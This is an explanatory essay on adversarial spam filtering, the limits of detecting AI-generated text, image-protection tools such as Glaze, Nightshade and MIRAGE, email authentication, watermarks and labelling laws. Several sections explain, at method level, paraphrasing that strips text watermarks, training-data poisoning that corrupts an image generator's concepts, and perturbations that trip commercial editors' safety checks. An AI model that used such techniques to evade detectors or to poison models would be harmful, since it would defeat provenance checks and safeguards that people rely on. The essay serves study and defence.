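The spam filters of the 1990s learned from past mail and did not account for spammers' reactions. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) instead modelled filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter gains from correct decisions and loses from mistakes, especially from blocking legitimate mail. The spammer gains when a message gets through but loses something with each change to it, since a heavily altered message sells less. The spammer therefore looks for the changes that get the message past the filter with the smallest loss, and gives up if even that loss exceeds the value of a delivered message.

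Their improved filter accounts for this. When a message looks legitimate, the filter calculates which spam messages a spammer could profitably have turned into it and factors in how probable those messages are. The researchers tested the idea on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to a message or, in another version, replace up to 20 with synonyms. The table shows the results when blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

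| Filter | Spammer's changes | Spam missed (of 481) | Legitimate mail blocked (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Added words | 481 | 2 |
| Anticipating | Added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Anticipating | Synonyms | 164 | 1 |

Adding words cut the ordinary filter's detection rate from 80% to zero. The anticipating filter recovered the whole loss from added words, but only part of the loss from synonyms. It had a large advantage, however, because it was given the kinds of change the spammer could make and how much of a burden each one was. Real spammers can invent a new kind of change, as they did when they moved their text into pictures.

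The researchers also let the two sides keep taking turns, with the spammer adding words each time, and the game never settled down. The spammer added innocent-looking words until the filter learned to associate them with spam, then switched to another set. The first set gradually came to look innocent again, and the spammer went back to it. The filter's performance alternated between two levels instead of steadily worsening, and the anticipating filter did better than an ordinary one in every round. An endless arms race can therefore leave the defender no worse off after many rounds than after a few.

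Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knew exactly how the filter worked. Real spammers have to learn this, often by opening an account with the provider and sending themselves test messages. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, measured how many test messages they need. They trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and simulated an attacker who could see only whether each test message was blocked. The attacker tried to disguise a spam message by changing as few words as possible.

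A successful attempt typically took between 9,000 and 261,000 tests, depending on the filter and the list of words the attacker tried. The disguise typically changed between 10 and 34 words, and more than half the time it needed at most 17% more changes than the best possible disguise. But the attacker could not start in 16% of attempts against one filter and 28% against the other. The researchers thought that a real spammer would often get past this by starting from different messages, and that someone who knew the subject well would need far fewer tests.

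The newer, more sophisticated filter, which used a method equivalent to logistic regression, was easier to fool. The attacker typically needed to change only 10 to 12 words to get past it, compared with 23 to 34 for naive Bayes. The newer filter gave very large weights to more words, so a few well-chosen changes had a big effect. A filter that scores better on old spam may therefore be weaker against someone trying to beat it.

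Even 261,000 tests add only about a quarter of one per cent to the total for a spammer who then sends 100 million messages, but they would be a serious obstacle for someone trying to get a single message through. A provider can also watch for accounts that receive thousands of near-identical tests. Lowd and Meek left open whether a successful disguise would still work after the provider retrains its filter.

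### Can AI-written text become undetectable?

A sceptic could accept all this and still argue that AI fakes are different, because spam remains recognisable as spam whereas AI output may become indistinguishable from human work. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) make this argument mathematically in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* They use total variation (TV), which is the largest difference, across all kinds of text, between how often AI produces that kind and how often people do. TV is 0 if AI and people write identically and 1 if their writing never overlaps.

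Suppose AI-written and human posts are alike except that 60% of the AI's posts contain a certain phrase, compared with 40% of people's. The total variation distance (TV) between them is then 0.2. A detector that flags the phrase has a detection rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 40%. No detector's detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by more than the TV, so one that wrongly flags 1% of human posts can catch at most 21% of the AI's.

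The same rule limits the detector's AUC:

**AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2**

If the total variation distance (TV) between two sources is 0.2, no detector can have an AUC above 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. An AUC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. The limit applies to any two sources, so it covers images and audio as well as text.

The formula does not show how small TV is or whether it will keep falling. Sadasivan's team assumed that better models write more like people, and tested this in two ways. They trained small models on artificial text for which they could calculate TV exactly, and estimated TV for four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, after sorting its vocabulary into five groups. TV fell in both tests as the models grew. But companies now train chatbots to be helpful and follow instructions as well as to imitate human writing, and that additional training can give them a recognisable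 style. A general model may therefore be easy to detect even if it writes very well. A model trained specifically to copy a person's writing would be closer to the case that worries sceptics.

Sadasivan and colleagues also showed that existing detectors could fail well before they reached this limit. They had a second AI model paraphrase AI-written news passages up to five times in a row. Five rounds took about 36 seconds per passage. At a false positive rate of 1%, paraphrasing cut the detection rate of a watermark detector from 99.3% to 9.7% and that of a trained detector from 100% to 60%. Human raters judged that about 70% of the paraphrases preserved the content well and 89% were well written, so evasion somewhat reduced the quality of the text.

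Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the formula but object that it describes a detector with only one sample. A social media account may have hundreds of posts, and small differences add up across them. Suppose an investigator in the example above collects 100 independent posts from each account and flags accounts that use the phrase in more than 50. The detection rate rises from 60% to about 97%, and the false positive rate falls from 40% to less than 2%.

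For the best possible detector, the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to:

**(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − AUC))**

Halving the total variation distance therefore roughly quadruples the number of samples needed, but detection remains possible unless the two kinds of writing are exactly alike. In experiments with several language models, Chakraborty and colleagues found that detection improved as detectors had more text to analyze. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, notes that the pessimistic result does not account for the number of texts or their length.

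This reply helps a platform investigating a busy account or a large spam campaign, but it is much less useful for a single short item, such as a cloned voice in a brief phone call. The samples must also come from the same source, so an abuser can make detection harder by using many accounts or mixing AI output with human work.

The formula matters less for spam filters than for AI-fake detectors. An advertisement for fake pills is spam however well it is written, and honest people also use AI to write email, so a spam filter does not need to identify who wrote a message. It can look for the offer, link or request that the spammer has to keep for the message to be profitable. A deepfake detector has to determine whether AI made an item, so it loses evidence as AI output becomes more like genuine recordings.

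### What AI writing changes for spam and phishing

AI can word a message differently for every recipient at little cost. This weakens similarity matching and removes the spelling mistakes that once gave many scams away. Yet recent figures from Kaspersky and Virus Bulletin show no collapse in filtering. Spam's share of email fell slightly in 2025, and most commercial filters tested in May 2026 still caught nearly all spam. Both results cover all spam, including messages written without AI, so filters could be doing somewhat worse on AI-written messages. But if AI had made ordinary spam much harder to catch, those filters would have had trouble matching their earlier results.

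The tests are less informative about phishing, in which a criminal impersonates someone the victim trusts, usually to get a password or money. AI could help criminals most with messages written for a particular person, and Virus Bulletin's sample may include few of those. Ferrara describes a 2006 experiment in which Indiana University researchers sent phishing emails to see how many people would give up their login details. The emails succeeded 16% of the time when they came from an unknown sender and 72% when they appeared to come from a friend.

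In 2006 a criminal had to find out who each victim's friends were and write a suitable message. AI can now do much of that work. If personalisation had the same effect today, each message that reached an inbox would be 4.5 times as likely to succeed. A filter that had been catching 99% of phishing would have to catch about 99.8% to keep the number of victims the same. Filters could therefore keep the same detection rates while phishing did more harm.

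Crime statistics cannot yet show how often this happens, because victims often cannot tell whether AI wrote the message that deceived them.

### Do repeated evasions show that filtering fails?

The number of evasions is a poor measure of harm unless we also know how long each one works. Suppose a filter normally misses 1% of spam. At the start of every 30-day month, spammers all adopt a new trick, and the filter misses 50% until its developers update it. If the update takes one day, the filter misses 2.6% of spam over the month. If it takes 15 days, the filter misses 25.5%. Spammers beat the filter 12 times a year in both cases, but users receive nearly ten times as much spam when updates take 15 days.

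Large email providers have usually kept up with new evasions, thanks to their users' reports. In the TREC tests, newer spam was also no harder to catch, which fits poorly with the sceptics' prediction that filters would steadily get worse. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman were unsure whether spam was becoming harder to catch or spammers were "simply rotating from one technique to another". Such rotation would resemble the cycle in Dalvi's repeated game.

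Sceptics are right that the work of updating filters never ends. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) notes that collecting and labelling new examples is expensive. It combines several classifiers into a system that detects when its accuracy may be slipping and retrains itself without human help. In tests on blog spam, the system had to retrain far less often. Ferrara describes massive investment in filtering by companies such as Google and Microsoft, and suggests that further improvements may no longer be worth their cost. A small provider may be unable to afford the same upkeep, even if the methods are well known.

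Email filters have usually recovered from new evasions, but keeping them up to date is a permanent expense. Developers of deepfake detectors may find it harder to respond quickly, because people who are fooled by a new kind of fake will not report it.

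## The case for altering images before they are shared

Detectors can only work after a fake exists, and a sexual deepfake may reach a victim's classmates before any platform scans it. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, made this objection and proposed that people alter their photographs before posting them, so that AI models edit them badly. Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026), in *BODYBENCH*, call such alterations one of the few technical defences against sexual deepfakes that work before harm occurs.

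The owner of a picture can also use these tools without waiting for anyone else. Artists who want to keep their work out of AI training can otherwise join an opt-out list or add a notice to their website telling automated programs not to copy the work. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) points out that AI companies can ignore both, and that artists cannot reliably tell whether they have. Lawsuits take years. Artists could stop posting their work, but many of them find customers by posting it. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people in the art community. Over 95% of the artists posted work online, and 53% of those had cut back or expected to because of AI imitation.

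### How a small change misleads a model

Before an AI model edits or learns from a picture, it converts the pixels into features, a list of numbers that summarises what the picture shows. Two photographs of the same face should have similar features even if few of their pixels match. A protection tool runs its own copy of the feature extractor, the part of the model that does this conversion. It then searches for a barely noticeable change to the pixels that moves the features towards those of a different picture, called the target.

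In symbols, *x* is the original picture, *t* the target, *δ* the change and Φ the feature extractor. The tool solves:

**minimise over *δ*: distance(Φ(*x* + *δ*), Φ(*t*)), subject to size(*δ*) ≤ *p***

The tool looks for the change, no larger than *p*, that brings the picture's features closest to the target's. A higher *p* allows stronger protection but leaves more visible marks. PhotoGuard, which Salman's team built, lets each colour value change by at most 16 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Glaze instead limits a score that estimates how different the original and altered pictures look to people.

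In each round, PhotoGuard calculates whether raising or lowering each colour value in the photograph would bring the features closer to the target. It then moves each value a small step in that direction and cuts back any change that exceeds the limit. The original version ran 200 rounds per photograph.

Tiny changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 values. Suppose a feature were a weighted sum of these values, with weights of either 0.001 or −0.001. Moving each value by four steps, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, would raise the feature by 786,432 × 4 × 0.001, or about 3,146. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically changing the feature by only three or four. Real features are more complicated, but PhotoGuard's tests showed a similar contrast. Random noise as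 strong as the computed change left the edits almost the same.

### Face recognition

*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) introduced the earliest of the well-known tools, before today's image generators existed. The tool was a response to companies such as Clearview AI, which had collected more than 3 billion online photographs to train a face recognition model. If Alice posts only photographs whose features Fawkes has moved towards those of an actor, a company that trains on them will learn the wrong features for her. When a street camera later records her real face, the company's model will fail to match it to her photographs and will give someone else's name.

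In the 2020 tests, Fawkes prevented recognition at least 95% of the time. It succeeded every time against commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++, which the researchers trained on altered photographs of themselves and then tested on unaltered ones. Few people can control every photograph a service learns from, as the researchers did, because friends, employers and newspapers post pictures too. When half the training photographs were unaltered, Fawkes still succeeded more than 80% of the time, using an added decoy identity.

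### Imitating a style or a person by fine-tuning

Glaze protects artists from people who fine-tune a model on their work, which takes as few as 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. The features a model extracts from a painting describe its subject and layout as well as its style, so a protection tool that shifts all of them wastes most of the change it is allowed to make to the image. Glaze instead uses AI to redraw the painting in another style, such as Van Gogh's, and then alters the original so that its features move toward those of the redrawn version. Both pictures show the same subject, so their features differ mostly in style.

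Shan, Cryan and colleagues tested this in 2023 by fine-tuning models on the work of four living artists and 195 historical ones. They showed artists the imitations alongside the originals. When Stable Diffusion, a popular open image generator, imitated the living artists, the raters judged the protection successful 94.3% of the time, compared with 4.6% when the pictures had no protection. The rate was still 87.2% when three-quarters of an artist's online work was unprotected. However, several raters could spot flaws even in imitations of unprotected work but doubted that the public would notice, so buyers might accept some imitations that the artists considered failures.

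Image generators known as diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), Mist, another tool from 2023, disrupts this noise removal instead of the style features. This helps it survive some later processing of the picture, but it leaves more visible marks than Glaze. *Mist* (2023) reports that the tool spoiled several methods of imitation and was the only one in the comparison to survive cropping and resizing. The paper supports this with example pictures but gives no success rate like Glaze's.

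People can fine-tune a model on someone's face in the same way, often with a method called DreamBooth. *Anti-DreamBooth* (2023) describes a tool that degrades the resulting pictures of the person. Silverer, the Australian prototype, has the same aim. In a test with four training photographs, Anti-DreamBooth still worked when two were protected but did worse when only one was. Its developers thought social media companies could solve this problem by protecting every upload, with lawmakers' support.

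### Training on scraped pictures

Glaze does little against a company that trains a general model on billions of pictures, because few of those pictures will be protected. Nightshade, from the same laboratory, aims to corrupt the general model for everyone who uses it. For example, it takes a real photograph of a dog and shifts its features towards those of a cat. Anyone who checks the training data sees a correctly captioned dog, but the model learns to connect the word "dog" with cat features. After training on enough of these images, the model produces cats when users ask for dogs.

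A small number of altered pictures can corrupt how a model draws a subject because only a small part of the training data concerns any one subject. The word "dog", for example, appears with about 0.1% of pictures. In the 2023 tests, about 100 altered pictures were enough to corrupt a subject in the newest version of Stable Diffusion. With 200, Nightshade succeeded more than 84% of the time on all four models tested. The damage spread to related words such as "puppy" and "husky", so users could not avoid it by rewording their requests. Nightshade also worked at least 72% of the time when the researchers used one model to compute the changes and tried to corrupt another.

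The figure of 100 depends on how many other pictures the model is learning from. The researchers mixed the altered pictures into 100,000 new ones. If 0.1% of those had "dog" in the caption, there would be about 100 ordinary dog pictures, and 100 altered ones would double the number. In further tests, the number of altered pictures needed grew in proportion to the number of ordinary pictures of related subjects, and averaged 2% of it. A company that added 100 million pictures would have about 100,000 ordinary dog pictures, and corrupting the word would take at least 2,000 altered ones. One artist is unlikely to manage that, and the researchers suggested that large owners such as Disney might coordinate their choice of subjects.

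Nightshade does not replace Glaze. On the Nightshade website, its developers told artists whose style others might copy to apply both tools before posting pictures, Nightshade first and then Glaze.

### Editing a single photograph

An abuser can edit a single photograph without training a model. PhotoGuard has two ways to interfere with such edits. The simpler one alters the photograph so that the editing model encodes it more like a plain grey image, which leaves the model little of the original to work with. But the model can still follow the written instruction. When the researchers protected a photograph of two men and asked for a wedding scene, the model still produced two men in wedding suits, though with visible flaws. The stronger method searches for a change that makes the model's final output grey, whatever the instruction. This requires far more computing, and the researchers had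 to approximate it because the full calculation did not fit in their graphics card's memory.

A 2023 test of both versions of the protection used 60 edits by Stable Diffusion. Each edit of a protected photograph was compared with the same edit of the original, using a standard similarity score on which identical pictures score 1. The average was 0.75 for photographs with random noise added, 0.58 for the simpler protection and 0.50 for the stronger one.

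These scores show that PhotoGuard changed the edits, but not that it would have prevented a harmful one. Qiwei and colleagues later found that the same score was almost unrelated to whether an edit showed nudity. They also found that, even under unrealistically favourable conditions, only one of four protection tools stopped sexual edits.

### Newer designs

*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 30 papers on this kind of image protection in leading venues since 2024, and shows that ordinary AI image tools can remove several of the protections. Some of the new designs make protection faster or more selective. DiffVax trains a network that produces the change in one pass instead of searching afresh for each photograph. *TarPro* (Shen, Quan and colleagues, 2025) tries to block only sexual edits and leave ordinary ones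 working. The owner of a photograph cannot know what an abuser will ask for, so *SPIN* (2026) computes a single change against many paths the editing process could take. It beat the tools it was compared with even on instructions it had not been designed around.

*Copying As Defense* (Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that makes an AI image editor mostly copy the original photograph instead of altering it. Recent editors divide their "attention", a set of weights that adds up to 100%, among the photograph, the written instruction and the new picture in progress. An earlier tool, DeContext, reduced the photograph's share so that the editor would fail to reproduce the person in it. But this left more attention for the instruction, and the editor could still produce a convincing fake. The new tool pushes the photograph's share towards 100% in the early stages of editing,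 leaving little for the instruction. On average, 81.4% of edits succeeded on unprotected photographs, 43.0% with DeContext and 24.0% with the new tool.

All these methods need access to an editing model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI and Google do not give. Finding a protective change by trial and error would take thousands of requests and cost more than $50 per photograph. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) instead exploits the safety check that commercial editors run on each uploaded picture. It uses several public models as substitutes for the companies' private ones, and moves a photograph's features towards those of prohibited material, such as gore, so that the editor refuses any request to edit it. This worked more than 88% of the time on OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's editors, where older tools had very little success.

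MIRAGE is designed to cause false positives in a model's safety check, so a friend who only wants to brighten the photograph will also get a refusal. An abuser can avoid the check by running an open model without one.

### Raising the cost of misuse

The makers of the best-known tools do not promise lasting protection. The Glaze team warns on its website that the program is "not a permanent solution against AI mimicry", because a future method could overcome it and expose art that people have already posted. The team hopes to protect artists while slower legal and regulatory efforts take effect. It keeps the program's code private to make attacks harder to design. It also compares its tools to spam filters and antivirus scanners, which are valuable even without a guarantee that they will stop future attacks.

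Salman's team likewise wanted to make abuse harder. People could already fake photographs by hand, but AI made it easy for anyone. If protection means a fake takes an evening instead of a minute, a bored teenager may give up, reducing the number of attempts. Someone determined to hurt a particular person may carry on or look for another picture. *BlurGuard* (2025), which describes a related tool, acknowledges that protection fails once an unprotected copy is public. Most adults may already have hundreds of unprotected photos online.

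Nightshade's developers wanted to put "a small incremental price" on each picture that a company takes without permission, so that buying a licence becomes a realistic alternative, according to *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024). Ben Zhao, one of the developers, told Scientific American that this could "theoretically" persuade companies to pay.

If a licence cost $1 per picture and checking a picture for Nightshade cost a tenth of a cent, licensing a million pictures would cost $1 million and checking them would cost $1,000. Licensing would be cheaper only if checks often failed and a corrupted model was very expensive to repair. Both were plausible in 2023. One check that Nightshade's developers tried caught 47% of altered pictures and wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary ones, and the first version of Stable Diffusion had cost about $600,000 to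 train. However, a company could limit its loss by going back to an earlier version of its model.

Shan and colleagues also argue that Nightshade would help artists even if companies could detect it perfectly. A company that discards every altered picture stops training on that artist's work, which is what the artist wanted. The argument fails if the company cleans the pictures instead, and researchers have since built a program, LightShed, that cleans them.

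Although these tools appeal to people who cannot rely on AI companies, Salman and colleagues concluded that lasting protection would need the companies' help. Developers could train each new model to fail on photographs protected against the old one. A photograph altered today would then stay protected, but only as long as developers chose to do this or the law required them to.

### Uptake and the response of AI companies

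Artists adopted the tools quickly. Nightshade had 250,000 downloads in its first five days. Glaze reached five million in 21 months and later almost seven million, according to University of Chicago Magazine. The University of Cambridge put their combined total at nearly nine million in mid-2025.

Download counts do not measure how many people use the programs or how many pictures they protect, since one artist may download several versions. Even if every download had led to ten protected pictures, the 90 million total would be less than 2% of the 5 billion in LAION-5B, a large collection that developers have used to train image generators. The share could be much higher for particular artists or styles. Protecting a picture can also be slow. In the original tests, Glaze took an average of 1.2 minutes per picture on a powerful graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor, but an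 artist who uses both programs told Scientific American that a single picture can take hours. The Glaze team later set up a free web service for artists who work on phones or older computers.

There is no good evidence that the tools have made AI companies scrape less or pay more. Nightshade's developers told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about their work before publishing it, but that shows only that the companies knew. In 2025, after a public argument over images imitating the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, OpenAI announced that it would block some requests for pictures in the style of living artists, but nothing connects the decision to Glaze or Nightshade. Getty Images, Disney and Universal were also suing makers of image generators that year, so even a clear rise in licensing would be hard to attribute to the tools.

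## The case for verifying where a message or image came from

Advocates of authentication argue that it is easier to verify honest sources than to recognise dishonest content. A bank has good reason to prove that it sent a message, and a fraudster posing as the bank cannot easily produce the same proof. Unlike a detector, which needs retraining whenever fakes change, a signature check works the same way however convincing the fake is. Email providers have used this approach for about twenty years, and AI companies and camera makers are now applying it to pictures, video and audio.

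### How a mail server checks the sender

Anyone can put a false address in the "From" line of an email. Three standards help a receiving server detect this by using records that the owner of a domain publishes in the domain name system, the internet's public directory.

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) checks the sending server. A bank publishes the IP addresses of the servers that may send its mail. Each message has a return address for delivery failures, which the reader usually doesn't see. The receiving server looks up the list for the domain in that address and checks whether the sending server is on it.
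- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) checks a signature. The bank's server computes a short fingerprint of the message and signs it with a secret key. The receiving server checks the signature with a public key from the bank's records. The check fails if someone has changed the signed parts or used a different key.
- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) links these checks to the "From" line. A message passes if SPF or DKIM succeeded for the domain that the reader sees there. The bank also publishes an instruction for messages that fail, which can be to deliver them as usual, treat them as suspicious or reject them.

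Suppose a criminal sends a message with the domain of Northbank, an invented bank, in the "From" line. If the return address also uses Northbank's domain, SPF fails because the criminal's server is not on Northbank's list. The criminal can pass SPF by using a return address at their own domain, and can add a valid DKIM signature for that domain. But that domain doesn't match the one in the "From" line, so DMARC fails and the receiving server can follow Northbank's instruction to reject the message.

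| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, from Northbank | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Forged, with Northbank's return address | Fails | No valid signature | Fails |
| Forged, with the criminal's return address and signature | Passes for the criminal's domain | Passes for the criminal's domain | Fails |
| Sent openly from a lookalike domain | Passes | Passes | Passes |

In the last row, the criminal gets around the system in the simplest way, by registering a domain that resembles Northbank's and publishing correct records for it. Messages sent from a Northbank employee's hacked account will usually pass every check too. Authentication establishes which domain a message came from, but the receiver still has to decide whether to trust that domain.

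Legitimate mail sometimes fails these checks. If a university forwards a bank's email to a graduate's Gmail account, the university's server won't be on the bank's list of approved servers, so SPF can fail. DKIM will still pass if the university leaves the message unchanged, but a mailing list that adds a footer can break the signature.

### Why authentication helped even though spammers adopted it first

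SenderID, a standard similar to SPF, came out in 2004, and at first spammers used it more than legitimate senders did. They registered new domains and published records proving that their spam came from those domains. A filter that treated a valid record as a sign of honesty would have let more spam through.

SenderID was still useful because it let filters tie a sender's reputation to a verified domain. Many filters keep a list of trusted senders whose mail they always deliver. A spammer could get past such a filter by putting Amazon's address for receipts in the "From" line, unless the filter could authenticate the sender. SenderID let filters deliver real Amazon receipts and flag other mail that claimed to come from that address as suspicious. Filters could also count complaints against each domain without including complaints about forged mail. By 2007, almost 40% of legitimate email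 complied with SenderID.

Spammers can abandon a domain once it has a bad reputation, so how well verification deters them depends largely on how receivers treat new domains. Suppose a domain costs $10. If a spammer can send 100,000 messages before receivers block it, the domain adds a hundredth of a cent per message. If receivers accept only 1,000 messages from a domain with no record of good behaviour, the domain adds one cent per message.

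### The 2024 Gmail and Yahoo rules

In 2024, Gmail and Yahoo began to require authentication from bulk senders, defined as those sending at least 5,000 messages a day to their users. Bulk senders must use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, keep spam complaints below 0.3% and offer one-click unsubscribe, according to EmailCloud's *Gmail and Yahoo Require Authentication for Bulk Senders*. Both providers phased in enforcement. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* lists temporary error messages that identify the failed check and notify the sender that Gmail has slowed down its mail. According to Webex's *New Gmail and Yahoo sending requirements*, both providers would start rejecting a percentage of non-compliant mail by April 2024 and then increase that percentage.

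Before its 2024 rules, Google had already started to require some form of authentication from everyone who wrote to a Gmail address. The number of unauthenticated messages that Gmail users received then fell by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. After the 2024 rules, the number fell by 65%, or 265 billion messages that year, and 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice, according to Google figures reported by tech360.tv. If Google measured both falls in the same way and the second began where the first ended, about 9% of the original number remained. Valimail, which sells authentication services, reports in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* that 2.5 million domains published new authentication records in the first 60 days of 2024.

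The threat of having their mail refused evidently persuaded many senders to authenticate it, but these figures do not measure fraud. An honest newsletter that starts signing its messages lowers the count of unauthenticated mail just as much as a forger who gives up. Authentication also does not stop criminals from committing business email compromise through lookalike domains or hijacked accounts.

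### Signed records for photographs

The closest counterpart to DKIM for pictures is C2PA, a standard written by an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A camera that follows the standard computes a fingerprint of each photograph, adds information about how it made the picture and signs the result. This provenance record travels with the file as metadata, and editing programs can add their own signed entries. To check the record, a viewer's software recomputes the fingerprint and verifies the signatures. Google's Pixel 10 phones attach records that include edits and any use of generative AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID*.

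A valid record proves that the holder of a particular key signed this information and that nobody has changed the file since, but not that the scene was real. Someone could photograph a deepfake on a screen and get a valid record of a genuine photograph.

A missing record proves very little. Most existing pictures never had one, and a screenshot makes a new file without the original record. Tech Newsday notes that metadata can also disappear as files move between platforms. Signatures make a record hard to forge, but an abuser can still get rid of a record that discloses a picture is AI-generated by posting a screenshot instead.

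### Watermarks in AI-generated images

A watermark is part of the picture itself, so it can survive a screenshot. In a simple version, a secret pattern assigns a plus or a minus to every pixel. The generator makes each plus pixel one step brighter and each minus pixel one step darker, a change too small to see. The detector then adds up the brightness of the plus pixels and subtracts the brightness of the minus pixels.

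In a picture of a million pixels, the watermark adds one million to this total. In an unmarked picture, the pluses and minuses mostly cancel out. If brightness typically varies by 50 steps, they leave a random remainder of around 50,000, so the watermark adds 20 times the typical remainder. Cropping the picture to a quarter of its area reduces the watermark's contribution to 250,000 and the typical remainder to 25,000, so the ratio falls to ten. With only a hundredth of the picture left, the ratio is two, and about one unmarked picture in 44 would score as high by chance. Meta's watermark reader also had trouble with crops, though perhaps for different reasons.

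Google's watermark, SynthID, uses trained neural networks instead of a fixed pattern. Google introduced it in 2023, and OpenAI began adding it to images alongside C2PA records in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* that Google opened its detector to everyone in October 2026. The detector's website recognises only material made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao (Novak, 2026, *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*).

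SynthID has helped fact-checkers expose political fakes. In July 2026, Snopes found the watermark in a picture that appeared to show US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed. The watermark had survived screenshots and sharing across several platforms. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) used SynthID to trace a fake picture of Britain's home secretary to OpenAI's tools. The watermark helped to correct the McConnell deception only after the picture had spread widely, as eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) points out.

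A watermark is good evidence that one of the participating tools made or edited a picture, but it may not show how much of the picture is fake. Novak checked an AI-generated image of Donald Trump, the Texas politician Ken Paxton and the McDonald's character Grimace. Google's chatbot, Gemini, wrongly answered that Grimace had been added to a real photograph of the two men. Someone could also try to discredit a genuine photograph by making a trivial edit with a tool that adds a watermark.

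The absence of a watermark is much weaker evidence, because many AI tools do not add one that a given detector can read. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest to watermark reliably, because if the software adds the watermark as a final step, a user can delete that step. An abuser may also be able to remove a watermark by redrawing the picture with a model that doesn't add one, much as paraphrasing removed most watermarks from text in Sadasivan's experiment.

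Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 pictures are fake, 60% of the fakes come from tools that add a watermark, and 80% of those watermarks survive. The detector finds 480 fakes. Of the other 9,520 pictures, 520 are fake, so finding no watermark lowers the chance that a picture is fake from 10% to 5.5%. If abusers switch tools and only 5% of fakes have a readable watermark, finding no watermark lowers it only to 9.5%.

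### False alarms from Google's detector

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported on 21 October that Google's detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted the images said they were not. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

The people who posted the images could have been mistaken, for example if a staff member had used AI editing without telling them, and Full Fact called the images only "apparently real". But Google decided to update the detector, which makes it more likely that the detector was wrong. Five cases do not establish a false positive rate, but even rare errors can do damage in politics, because an opponent can cite Google's tool to dismiss a genuine photograph.

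Earlier, in February 2026, the photographer Berg (2026) had complained to Google that its detector was flagging his authentic photographs as AI-generated after he processed them with ordinary professional software. In January, The Intercept (2026) had asked Gemini three times about a doctored picture posted by the White House. The first answer was that Google's AI had been used to manipulate the picture, and the third was that Google's AI had not made it.

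Some of these errors may come from the chatbot rather than the watermark. Lead Stories' *Google Gemini SynthID Detector Confuses Results Within Same Chat* (2026) found that when users checked two files in one chat, the first result could make the second one wrong. In one case, Gemini missed the watermark in an AI-generated video because the user had first uploaded an image without one. The fact-checkers suspected this happened because Google built the detector into a chatbot. If so, putting the detector on a separate website should prevent this mistake.

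### What labelling laws require

Several governments now require AI companies to mark what their systems produce. The table gives the main duties as of December 2026.

| Place | Who must act | Main duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI providers | Put a machine-readable mark in synthetic text, images, audio and video | 2 August 2026 for new systems; 2 December 2026 for older ones |
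| European Union | Organisations that use AI | Disclose deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |
| California | AI providers | Put a hidden disclosure in images, audio and video | 2 August 2026 |
| California | Large platforms | Show users provenance data and avoid knowingly removing it | 1 January 2027 |
| California | Makers of cameras and recorders | Offer provenance data and include it by default | 1 January 2028 |
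| China | AI services and platforms | Add visible and hidden labels; platforms must check uploads for them | 1 September 2025 |
| India | AI services and large platforms | Label synthetic media; platforms must ask uploaders to declare it and check their answers | 20 February 2026 |

The European duties come from Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that a July 2026 amendment gave providers of older systems four extra months to add marks. That period ended on 2 December. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*. Signatories that provide AI systems promise to make their marks as hard to remove as they can and to offer a way to detect them,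 according to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

California also postponed its law, from January to August 2026. Each violation can cost $5,000 per day, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The law originally covered only AI systems with more than one million monthly users. An amendment of 30 September removed that threshold with immediate effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

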